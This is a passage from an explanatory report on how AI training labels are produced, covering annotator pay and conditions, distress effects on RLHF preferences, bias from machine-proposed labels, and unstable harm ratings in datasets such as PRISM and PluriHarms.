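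Later studies disagree about the effect of pay. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* reports few differences between pay rates. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, pay affected workers' satisfaction and whether they dropped out, but not how well they performed. The researchers think that the fear of rejection keeps quality up even when pay is very low. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon found that both the level and the structure of pay made a substantial difference.

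Bonuses are harder to design for judgements about appropriateness, because the developer needs some way to decide who was right. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* describes an experiment in which workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. That scheme could be bad for the student panel, because a student who noticed a hint that the other two missed would earn more by hiding it than by reporting it.

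### Pay and who takes the job

Most of these experiments cannot show how pay affects who applies. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded this effect by varying the pay only after workers had accepted the job, or by randomly assigning it to people from a pool who had agreed to hear about future tasks. This is a good way to measure motivation, but in an ordinary labour market people see the pay first and many go elsewhere.

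Very low pay can drive away nearly everyone. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that an offer of $0.25 for a learning task drew one participant in 12 hours. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that as pay falls below more people's reservation wages (the lowest pay they will accept for a job), the remaining workers may become less representative. Paying by the task also encourages workers to hurry, since they earn more by finishing more tasks.

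Workers can also quit a task partway through. Litman's *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk* examined 30 surveys from 2014 that paid between $1.88 and $8.57 an hour. A larger share of workers finished surveys that paid more per hour (correlation 0.39). Completion rates were also higher in surveys where workers spent longer on each question, and lower in long surveys. The data could not separate the effects of pay, time per question and length.

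Pay could therefore change the labels by changing who does the work, even if it had no effect on how hard any one person works. A developer that wants bereavement counsellors as annotators has to pay enough to recruit them, because giving students a larger bonus won't give them a counsellor's knowledge. None of the experiments above measured how much labels improve when higher pay attracts better-informed annotators.

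### Terms of work in 2025 and 2026

AI companies get much of their labelled data through other firms. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work. It reports accusations that several of these intermediaries paid less than the minimum wage or dismissed workers unfairly. The AI companies influence working conditions even when they don't employ the workers, because they set prices and deadlines and can move a contract to another supplier.

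The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and TechEquity (which campaigns on technology and economic inequality). Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 people who rate, label or write material for AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. They found participants through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and the figures don't represent the whole workforce.

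The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce real earnings to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce them to about $11.80. A quarter of the workers were not paid for training, and about half were not paid for the tests they had to take to qualify for work.

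Workers in Portugal, the United States, the United Kingdom, Argentina and Germany told AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, that Outlier, a platform for AI training work, mostly did not pay them for training and meetings. The interviewees' work included picking out "inappropriate" chatbot replies.

Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a safety system for ChatGPT. TIME reported on an earlier survey of 250 workers on five platforms, who spent 26.8% of their working time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work. Counting that time, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes low pay, unpaid work and trauma from disturbing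 material as continuing problems.

In the American survey, 69% of workers had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the times were often too short for accurate work. A rater at Telus, a company that supplies such workers, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for going over. Laux and colleagues set no time limit, and their annotators took longer when accuracy earned them money. Annotators who lose money by taking longer have an incentive to rush. A strict limit probably does more harm when annotators have to find problems in a long reply than when extra time wouldn't improve their work.

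Only 14% of the workers found it completely clear how their employer judged their work. About 83% said that at least once a month they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. (The report gives 87%, apparently counting everyone except the 13% who answered "never".) A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down, and that managers preferred workers to raise their average on other tasks rather than appeal. If such reviews are common, they could lower the scores of the annotators who know most.

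The report also describes a change in Google's instructions for rating AI answers on specialised subjects. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to pass such an answer to somebody else if they lacked the expertise to judge it. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A developer can tell that an item needs an expert when an annotator passes on it, but may not be able to tell when the annotator rates it, because the rating can look like any other.

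Some annotation work pays better. In July 2026 the supplier Claru advertised remote work at $20 to $35 an hour in its *Instruction Following Data Labeler* (2026). The job included yes-or-no judgements on whether a model had followed an instruction, and came with a detailed guide. Suppliers also recruit people with advanced degrees, but don't always use their knowledge. One worker with a doctorate told the American survey's researchers that a project had sought experts in particular areas of biology, but they did the same work as people without advanced degrees.

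People who use a finished dataset can rarely tell which of these conditions its annotators worked under. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Only 18.7% of the tasks had any information about whether the annotators were trained, though some annotators may have had training that nobody recorded. The papers also often left out pay. Without that information, researchers can't compare the labels of well-paid and badly paid annotators across existing datasets.

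### Unfair pay and bad labels

Campaigners and politicians often argue that low pay both harms data workers and puts the quality of AI systems at risk. UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter in which US legislators make both claims about poor working conditions. Either claim could be true without the other. The study that found no link between pay and performance nevertheless calls very low pay unethical. Röttger and colleagues paid annotators at least £16 an hour, yet those given only a short definition of hate speech still often disagreed.

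People who want better conditions for annotators therefore take a risk if they argue only that better conditions improve label quality. If a company found that leaving training unpaid had no effect on its labels, that argument would give it no reason to start paying for training, even though workers would still have given up their time for nothing. A company that raises wages out of fairness may not get better labels either. It may also need clearer instructions, more time per item or different annotators.

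### Could distress change what annotators prefer?

Working conditions might also affect the judgements of careful annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged distress could change which chatbot replies annotators prefer. An annotator who has read about abuse and suicide for weeks might favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. In the example of the grieving user, the annotator might choose a warm reply over one that asks the user whether she is thinking of killing herself. If many annotators worked under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

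This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from people who compare replies. They use invented numbers to show how such a shift could reach a chatbot. Suppose distress affects a fraction *f* of the labels and, in those labels, raises the probability that annotators choose the comforting reply by *δ*. That reply's overall share of choices then rises by *fδ*. If distress affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, annotators choose the comforting reply 53% of the time instead of 50%. A Bradley–Terry reward model would then score it about 0.12 points higher than the alternative.

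RLHF can magnify a small lead like this. Developers usually apply a penalty of strength *λ* to keep the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, a lead of 0.12 points multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 1.3 if *λ* is 0.5 and about 3.3 if *λ* is 0.1. How much a real chatbot would change depends on its training and on the other replies it could give.

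As with the student panel's shared errors, hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Nor would it give a very precise estimate of the shift if people in the same team tended to shift together. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between team members, 1,000 annotators give about the same precision as 48 independent ones.

There is good evidence of distress among people who do related work, but much less evidence of how it affects labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of strain among people who moderate content or label harmful material. In the American survey, 62% of workers said that their employer provided no mental health support, and one Telus worker described a "huge toll" from seeing videos of people dying. It is not known how many people who do this work also compare chatbot replies, although preference pairs can themselves contain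 distressing material. Distress might also affect labels differently than predicted, for example by making some annotators impatient with emotional language.

The most direct test would be to check whether annotators choose comforting replies more often as they see more distressing material. Only AI companies and their suppliers have the records this requires. The hypothesis would lose support if annotators' choices stayed stable over time, once researchers had allowed for changes in topics, models and instructions.

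Outsiders can test finished chatbots instead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that models trained on labels from distressed annotators will be especially comforting, and slow to move on to practical help, when users write about distress, loneliness or loss. General training for friendliness, by contrast, should make a model warmer on every subject. But a company might deliberately design its chatbot to comfort unhappy users, so this pattern alone would not show that the annotators were distressed.

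A company could get much stronger evidence by randomly giving some annotators a break from distressing material and then showing all annotators the same preference pairs. This would not add to anyone's distress, and if the annotators who had the break chose differently from the rest, the distressing material would be a likely cause.

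## Asking annotators to confirm a proposed label

Researchers can get labels faster by having a machine propose them and asking annotators only to confirm or reject each one. Annotators then judge whether the proposed label is acceptable instead of choosing one themselves, and for many items several labels are acceptable. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, distinguish a correct answer from a verifiable one, which only has to pass when a person checks it.

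Several things make annotators more likely to accept a proposed label. They tend to start from it and move away too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Many people also lean towards yes when asked whether a statement is right. Agreeing usually takes less effort, because rejecting a label may mean finding a better one. And if the only buttons are "yes" and "no", an annotator who is unsure, or who thinks neither label fits, still has to press one. A classifier that learns from yeses given too readily approves too much, as the example of the three students showed.

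*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these pressures on 2,784 people in the United States, who checked figures from companies' greenhouse gas tables. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?", but the researchers had chosen the values and planted the errors. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that they said yes more often.

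What annotators knew mattered more than the extra typing. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the project's rules to recognise. They didn't accept every value, though. Only 21% accepted one that was right for a technical reason few people knew. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators made no difference. People who had expressed doubts about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors than people who liked it.

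### One reply in four formats

In the earlier example, the reply offers condolences but ignores the user's wish to be with her dead father again. A student finds the reply kind but feels slightly uneasy about the user's remark.

| Format | What the student does | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm: "This reply is appropriate. Yes or no?" | Clicks "yes" | She let the label pass, perhaps with doubts. A "no" would have shown an objection but not its cause. |
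| Reject: "appropriate" is already filled in, and she clicks only to remove it | Nothing | Even less, since she may have approved, hesitated or skipped the item. |
| Open choice: "appropriate", "ignores the death", "ignores a possible danger" or "wrong tone" | Picks "ignores a possible danger" | She sees a particular fault, although the list may have put it in her mind. |
| The same choice with "unsure" | Picks "unsure" | Somebody who knows more should look at this reply. |

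The student has the same opinion in every row, but the dataset would record two approvals, one objection and one doubt. A developer can also ask annotators how likely the label is to be right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* describes a 2026 field experiment on a website where people label medical images. Stated probabilities gave more information than yes-or-no answers when what people were looking for was rare. After the researchers corrected the probabilities for systematic bias, classifiers trained on them also got better at finding rare cases.

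### Twenty-one students and a model's suggestions

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave label suggestions to people much like the students in the example. The 21 volunteers came from one social science course and had no training beyond written guidelines. They sorted German tweets into four categories: unrelated to the government's Covid-19 measures, commenting on them neutrally, supporting them, or opposing them.

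The researchers randomly split the students into three groups of seven. One group got no suggestions. Another got suggestions from a version of BERT trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third group got suggestions from the same model in round one, but in round two each student had a personal copy that was also trained on their own labels. Each round had 70 new tweets and 30 control tweets with expert labels.

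| Suggestions | Accuracy, round one | Accuracy, round two | Overall accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 68% | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed | 90% | 92% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Updated in round two | 84% | 82% | 83% | 0.65 |

Updating the suggestions did not help. However, the group with updated suggestions was already six points behind in round one, when both groups used the same model, so differences between the students probably explain much of the gap.

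The suggestions pulled labels towards the model's. Students who saw no suggestions mislabelled 29% of the control tweets, while those who saw fixed suggestions mislabelled 9%. But the control tweets came from the 200 that the model was trained on, and its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels 97% of the time. Only about two of the 60 control tweets therefore came with a wrong suggestion, too few to show whether students would accept wrong suggestions. The model was right about 68% of the time on tweets it had not been trained on, but no expert labelled the students' new tweets, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

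Beck, Lee and colleagues looked at acceptance rates instead. Students accepted 73% of the fixed suggestions in round one and 72% in round two, while the other group accepted 68% and 69%. The researchers concluded that the students had stayed critical. The steady rates suggest that the students' trust in the model didn't grow, but the suggestions could have swayed them from the start.

The students rejected some bad suggestions. The model often proposed "comment" for tweets that only sounded relevant, such as one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. The group with fixed suggestions changed 99 of these to "unrelated". Even so, that group labelled 41.5% of its new tweets "comment", compared with 34.6% in the group without suggestions. The suggestions could have pulled students towards the label the model proposed most often, or they could have improved the labelling, since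 the experts had used "comment" for 44.5% of their tweets.

The students worked at home, so the researchers could not compare speeds in detail. Accepting a suggestion took no clicks, while changing it meant selecting it and choosing from a menu. One student spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted nearly every suggestion. The researchers removed that student's labels, but a project that doesn't record times might well keep labels like these.

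Models trained on labels from the two groups that saw suggestions did better on the expert-labelled tweets than a model trained on the unaided group's labels. The suggestions had passed on some of the experts' knowledge. This is a good result for the method, but it depended on experts labelling the first 200 tweets.

### Labels that pass inspection

Annotators confirmed labels on a far larger scale for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that became a standard test for image classifiers. Its creators searched the web for each category name and showed the results to workers on Mechanical Turk, who selected the images that contained the object. A photograph found by searching for one breed of terrier was either added to the dataset as that breed or left out, and the workers did not know what the other categories were.

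Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, re-examined 10,000 ImageNet images. They took about 14 possible labels for each image from the original label and the predictions of ten models, then had workers judge each label separately, as ImageNet's creators had done. For nearly 40% of the images, workers confirmed another label at least as often as the original one.

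Some of those photographs show several objects, so two labels can both be right. But workers often confirmed as many as ten labels for images in which they saw only one object. Asking them to confirm labels left the search engines' mistakes largely uncorrected. People chose far fewer labels when the researchers gave them a short list and asked for the main object's label. Non-experts still can't tell 24 breeds of terrier apart, but a list shows them that there are different breeds to consider.

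For some pairs of categories that workers confused, none of the models Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at telling them apart. Models also learned quirks of how the dataset was collected. In photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people often thought the military uniform was the main object, but models still predicted the helmet. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (*Are we done with ImageNet?*, 2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's test images with a more careful procedure. Measured against these labels, recent models had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested.

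Asking annotators to confirm labels is also a weak way to compare good labels with slightly worse ones. Ding and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers verify, change or remove links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. Some links came from the human reference labels of eight datasets and some from two computer programs. The workers verified nearly all the links, and they verified the programs' links about as often as the human ones, or more often.

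Ding and colleagues conclude that standard tests are too strict, because they count a reasonable link as wrong if it differs slightly from the reference label. The result would look much the same if workers had accepted any plausible link, and the researchers mention the "default effect", people's tendency to keep the option already in place. Mixing in many deliberately wrong links would help to tell the two explanations apart.

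### Suggestions from language models on subjective tasks

The strongest recent evidence that suggested labels change annotators' judgements is in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025). They recruited 410 people to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them.

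| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority of people also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people gave | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 when tested on the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the annotators' labels, against which it was scored, had become closer to its own. Suggestions from Meta's Llama model had a similar effect, raising Llama's own F1 from 0.44 to 0.79. A researcher using the labels made with suggestions would also have concluded that "basing decisions on data" was a common motive for vaccination among New Yorkers, rather than a rare one.

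It is unclear which set of labels was better, because the themes were open to interpretation and Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels for comparison. GPT-4 may have noticed themes that people overlooked. But the experiment does show that a model's score on labels it helped to produce is not an independent test. People also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

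Researchers can see how a suggested label influences annotators by having them answer before they see it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student gave a diagnosis, saw the answer of a deliberately imperfect AI system, and could then change their own. By the X-rays' original labels, students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

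The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the same X-rays. They graded 23 of the 50 as borderline between healthy and diseased. Measured against the original labels, the students had gained 7.7 points on these borderline images but only 2.5 on the other 27. The AI had learned from other labels in the same collection, so it may mainly have taught the students how doubtful cases were labelled there. The new graders agreed little with one another before they discussed the images, so their labels aren't a reliable standard either.

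Suggestions don't always change labels this much. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark and label events in ambiguous videos, including as normal or abnormal. Proposals from a model cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent, but the overall variety of labels changed only slightly. People seem to have used the proposals mostly to find where events began and ended. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a smaller check, in which two people judged emotions in Polish texts. Hiding the language model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and agreement can stay high when both follow the same suggestion.

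### Safety professionals check supplied labels

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) presented a large, automatically generated set of prompts for training and testing chatbots in many languages. Models had labelled each prompt "harmful" or "benign". The researchers asked unpaid native or fluent speakers with professional experience in areas such as AI safety and content moderation to check these labels. Each form showed 20 prompts labelled harmful and 20 labelled benign, and asked whether each label matched what the prompt requested. The researchers received 15 submissions in 11 languages, with 600 judgements in all.

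| Answer | Prompts labelled harmful (300 judgements) | Prompts labelled benign (300 judgements) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 273 (91.0%) | 196 (65.3%) | 469 (78.2%) |
| Incorrect | 11 (3.7%) | 57 (19.0%) | 68 (11.3%) |
| Unsure | 8 (2.7%) | 37 (12.3%) | 45 (7.5%) |
| Skipped | 8 (2.7%) | 10 (3.3%) | 18 (3.0%) |

Neuwinger and colleagues explain that "correct" means that a respondent endorsed the label, not that the label was accurate. Respondents could also answer "unsure" or skip. If everyone who did so on a benign prompt had instead gone along with its label, endorsement would have been 81% rather than 65%.

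Some respondents thought that prompts labelled benign were still harmful despite a fictional or softened framing. They may have found real mistakes or interpreted the instructions differently. The benign prompts are used to measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, so if some of them are in fact harmful, the test counts justified refusals as failures.

In each of four languages, two people checked the same 40 prompts. The published figures imply that one Ukrainian speaker confirmed all 40 labels and the other only 27. The two English speakers agreed on 39 of 40, but their kappa was 0 because one of them answered "correct" every time, which makes their rate of agreement equal to what chance predicts. Someone who answers "correct" every time may have read carefully and found no mistakes, or may have trusted the labels, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

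### When confirmation is a sensible economy

Confirmation works well when most proposals are right and annotators can see when one is wrong. For a yes-or-no label, suppose that a share *e* of proposals is wrong, that annotators catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that they reject a share *w* of the right ones by mistake. The share of wrong labels left at the end is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The table uses the catch rates that Beck, Eckman and colleagues found for wrong digits and for rule errors, and an assumption that annotators reject 2% of correct proposals.

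| Wrong proposals | Wrong labels left if annotators catch 82% | Wrong labels left if annotators catch 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 22.1% |

A student who is wrong 20% of the time without proposals would do better with them in every case except the last. But the remaining errors will tend to come from the model, so annotators who see the same proposals will often make the same errors.

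A developer can save more by having people check only doubtful labels. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labels discussions between programmers as toxic or not, a second model flags the labels that are probably wrong, and people decide those cases. However, people never see the mistakes that the second model fails to flag.

Confirmation is also a reasonable way to look for serious errors. For *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well AI systems analyse public comments on proposed US regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of a language model's labels, with the labels visible. The researcher agreed with 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided, and marked two others unsure because the comments gave no clue about who had written them. The paper calls this "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation". To estimate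 how much the proposals influence people, a developer needs some annotators to label a random sample of the same items without seeing the proposals. Labels used to test the model that made the proposals should also come from unaided annotators.

For the replies to bereaved users, the developer could use a different format for each rule. Students can safely confirm or reject a machine's proposal that a reply acknowledges the death. The developer should ask about signs of danger as an open question, with "unsure" as a possible answer, and send the unsure cases to a clinician.

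## Harm ratings that change when the same person is asked again

An annotator who has no opinion about an item usually still has to answer, and the dataset records that answer like any other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that many ratings of chatbots may be answers of this kind. They want developers to check whether answers reflect a stable judgement before deciding how to combine the answers of people who disagree. Under their test, somebody who holds a view should give about the same answer when shown the same item again, or the same request in different words.

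### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers have studied this problem for about sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on people who had answered the same policy questions at different times, sometimes months apart. For many people and many issues, the first answer barely predicted the second. Converse called such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change a lot when researchers add "don't know" as an option.

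Sometimes people do form a view, but only when asked. Such a *constructed preference* depends on what they happen to notice. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. John Zaller, another political scientist, suggested that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A student rating the to-do-list reply might think of its coldness today and its usefulness next week.

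Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to sort annotators' answers into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the annotator had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
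| Measurement artifact | A misread item, or a misunderstood question or scale | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be fully settled | Use it for training |

Non-attitudes are much like random errors, except that the annotator had no view to misreport. Constructed preferences can resemble shared errors if the same wording sways most annotators in the same direction.

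### The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

The first test used the PRISM dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate their replies. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The scores measure how good people thought a reply was, rather than how harmful.

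Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 for identical prompts. Among pairs of prompts from the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9, they counted a pair as inconsistent if its harm ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs (19.9%), with an average gap of 34 points.

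The 15-point threshold was chosen because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. That is a low threshold, since about a third of differences would exceed it if they followed a bell curve centred on zero. The pairs are also only a loose test of consistency, because a person can consistently score a good reply higher than a bad reply to the same prompt. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the replies were practically identical in only 65.

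The researchers then dropped 21 pairs in which the same reply came from different models. This left 44 cases where one person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers read these cases and sorted them into the four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting and offer of help in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
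| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

The reply to "Hello" was suitable, and the researchers could not think of any preference that would explain ratings at both ends of the scale. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so they thought its score depended on how the rater read it.

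The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so, as they acknowledge, the percentages cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in ratings generally. They also relied on their own judgement of whether a preference was plausible when sorting the cases. The one "genuine" preference failed the stability test like the others, so they must have classified it on some other basis.

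PRISM was not designed to test whether people repeat their answers. At the start of a conversation, participants rated up to four replies from different models side by side, so their score for a plain greeting could depend on whether it appeared beside a refusal or a wittier reply. In later turns, they rated two replies from a single model. A model can easily give the same short reply twice, so some of the 44 cases may be two copies shown on the screen together. Scoring one copy 100 and the other 50 would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that the person's view had changed over time. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

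### The same request in different words

The second test did use ratings of harm. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, recruited Americans through Prolific at $15 an hour and kept the ratings of 100 of them. Each person rated how much harm a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts could do, on a scale from 0, marked by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, marked by one about how to traffic children.

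No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of similar prompts. For every pair, some annotators' two scores differed by at least 15 points, and 91 of the 100 annotators had at least one such gap. If each annotator's two scores for a pair count as one observation, the published breakdown implies that about a third of the 673 observations had a gap of more than 15 points.

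Many of these gaps may be reasonable. Li and colleagues had an AI model write the prompts as versions of the same request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar prompts could be meant to differ in harm. A researcher on the later study judged three of the seven pairs equivalent and chose the worse prompt in each of the other four. Nearly half of the large gaps were in those four pairs and went in the direction this researcher expected.

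The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether wording matters. For these, Ghafouri and colleagues counted only gaps of more than 30 points as inconsistent and found such gaps in 16.7% of observations.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
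| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people changed their ratings of the app, but some went up and others went down, so the averages barely moved. The reactor ratings fell by an average of 15 points with the second wording, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not remove that shift. One person rated the first wording 100 and the second 0.

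The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent. The first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising the reactor's power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering goal. But few people recruited through a website know enough about reactors to tell whether one request is more dangerous than the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people without that knowledge may give non-attitudes.

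On the four pairs of prompts that were meant to differ, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt at least 16 points higher in 7.9% of observations. The researchers interpret these 31 reversals as non-attitudes. However, one of the four pairs is a poor test, and it accounts for 11 of the reversals. Both of its prompts ask about household objects that people use to injure themselves, and in one the user claims to want to avoid the risks. The researchers expected annotators to rate that one as less harmful, but the instructions told annotators to consider misuse "regardless of what they say it is for", so a careful annotator would have ignored the user's explanation.

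Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. The average shift was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people making large changes. The sample is too small to add much evidence either way.

### Do less consistent annotators see less harm?

The most striking claim in the study is that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. To measure it across the whole of PluriHarms, where no prompt was repeated, the researchers had three AI models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

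inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1. The half with the lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all annotators alike gives too much influence to people whose judgements are unstable and permissive.

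The ratio has a serious weakness, because it compares ratings of *different* prompts. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about guns, ranging from how to buy them legally to how to smuggle them. The subject alarms the first annotator, who gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The second considers each request separately and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of five ratings have a variance of 1,000 for both people, the first annotator's ratio is about 0.02 and the second's is about 1.6. The second annotator's average rating is also lower, at 51 compared with 91.

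An annotator who reacts to the subject of a request and one who reacts to the request itself might each repeat their ratings exactly a week later, and the second has arguably done the job better. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so annotators who distinguish between them may look inconsistent. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect this difference between annotators.

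The researchers also simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of labels.

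Both figures would probably be lower for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in the ratings can easily change a yes to a no. There were no reference labels to show whether the changed labels were better. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

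Age, education, income, politics, race and several psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency in annotators' ratings. After allowing for these traits, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth. This is evidence against blaming a particular kind of worker and suggests that screening by background would not help. However, the annotators all came from one website and earned the same wage, so the result is little evidence about how training, supervision or pay affects consistency.

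### Inattention, noise or no opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the changing scores, noting that PluriHarms had already excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining annotators also told clear cases apart, with average ratings of 92 for plainly harmful prompts and 7 for plainly harmless ones.

The Goldman Sachs pair supports the researchers' reply, although someone can pass three checks and still have lapses during an hour of rating. Nearly everyone rated both prompts near zero, so a careless rating of either would usually have produced a large gap. Only 5% of annotators had a gap of more than 30 points on that pair, compared with 22% and 24% on the technical pairs. Lapses can explain only part of the difference, unless people were far more careless with technical prompts.

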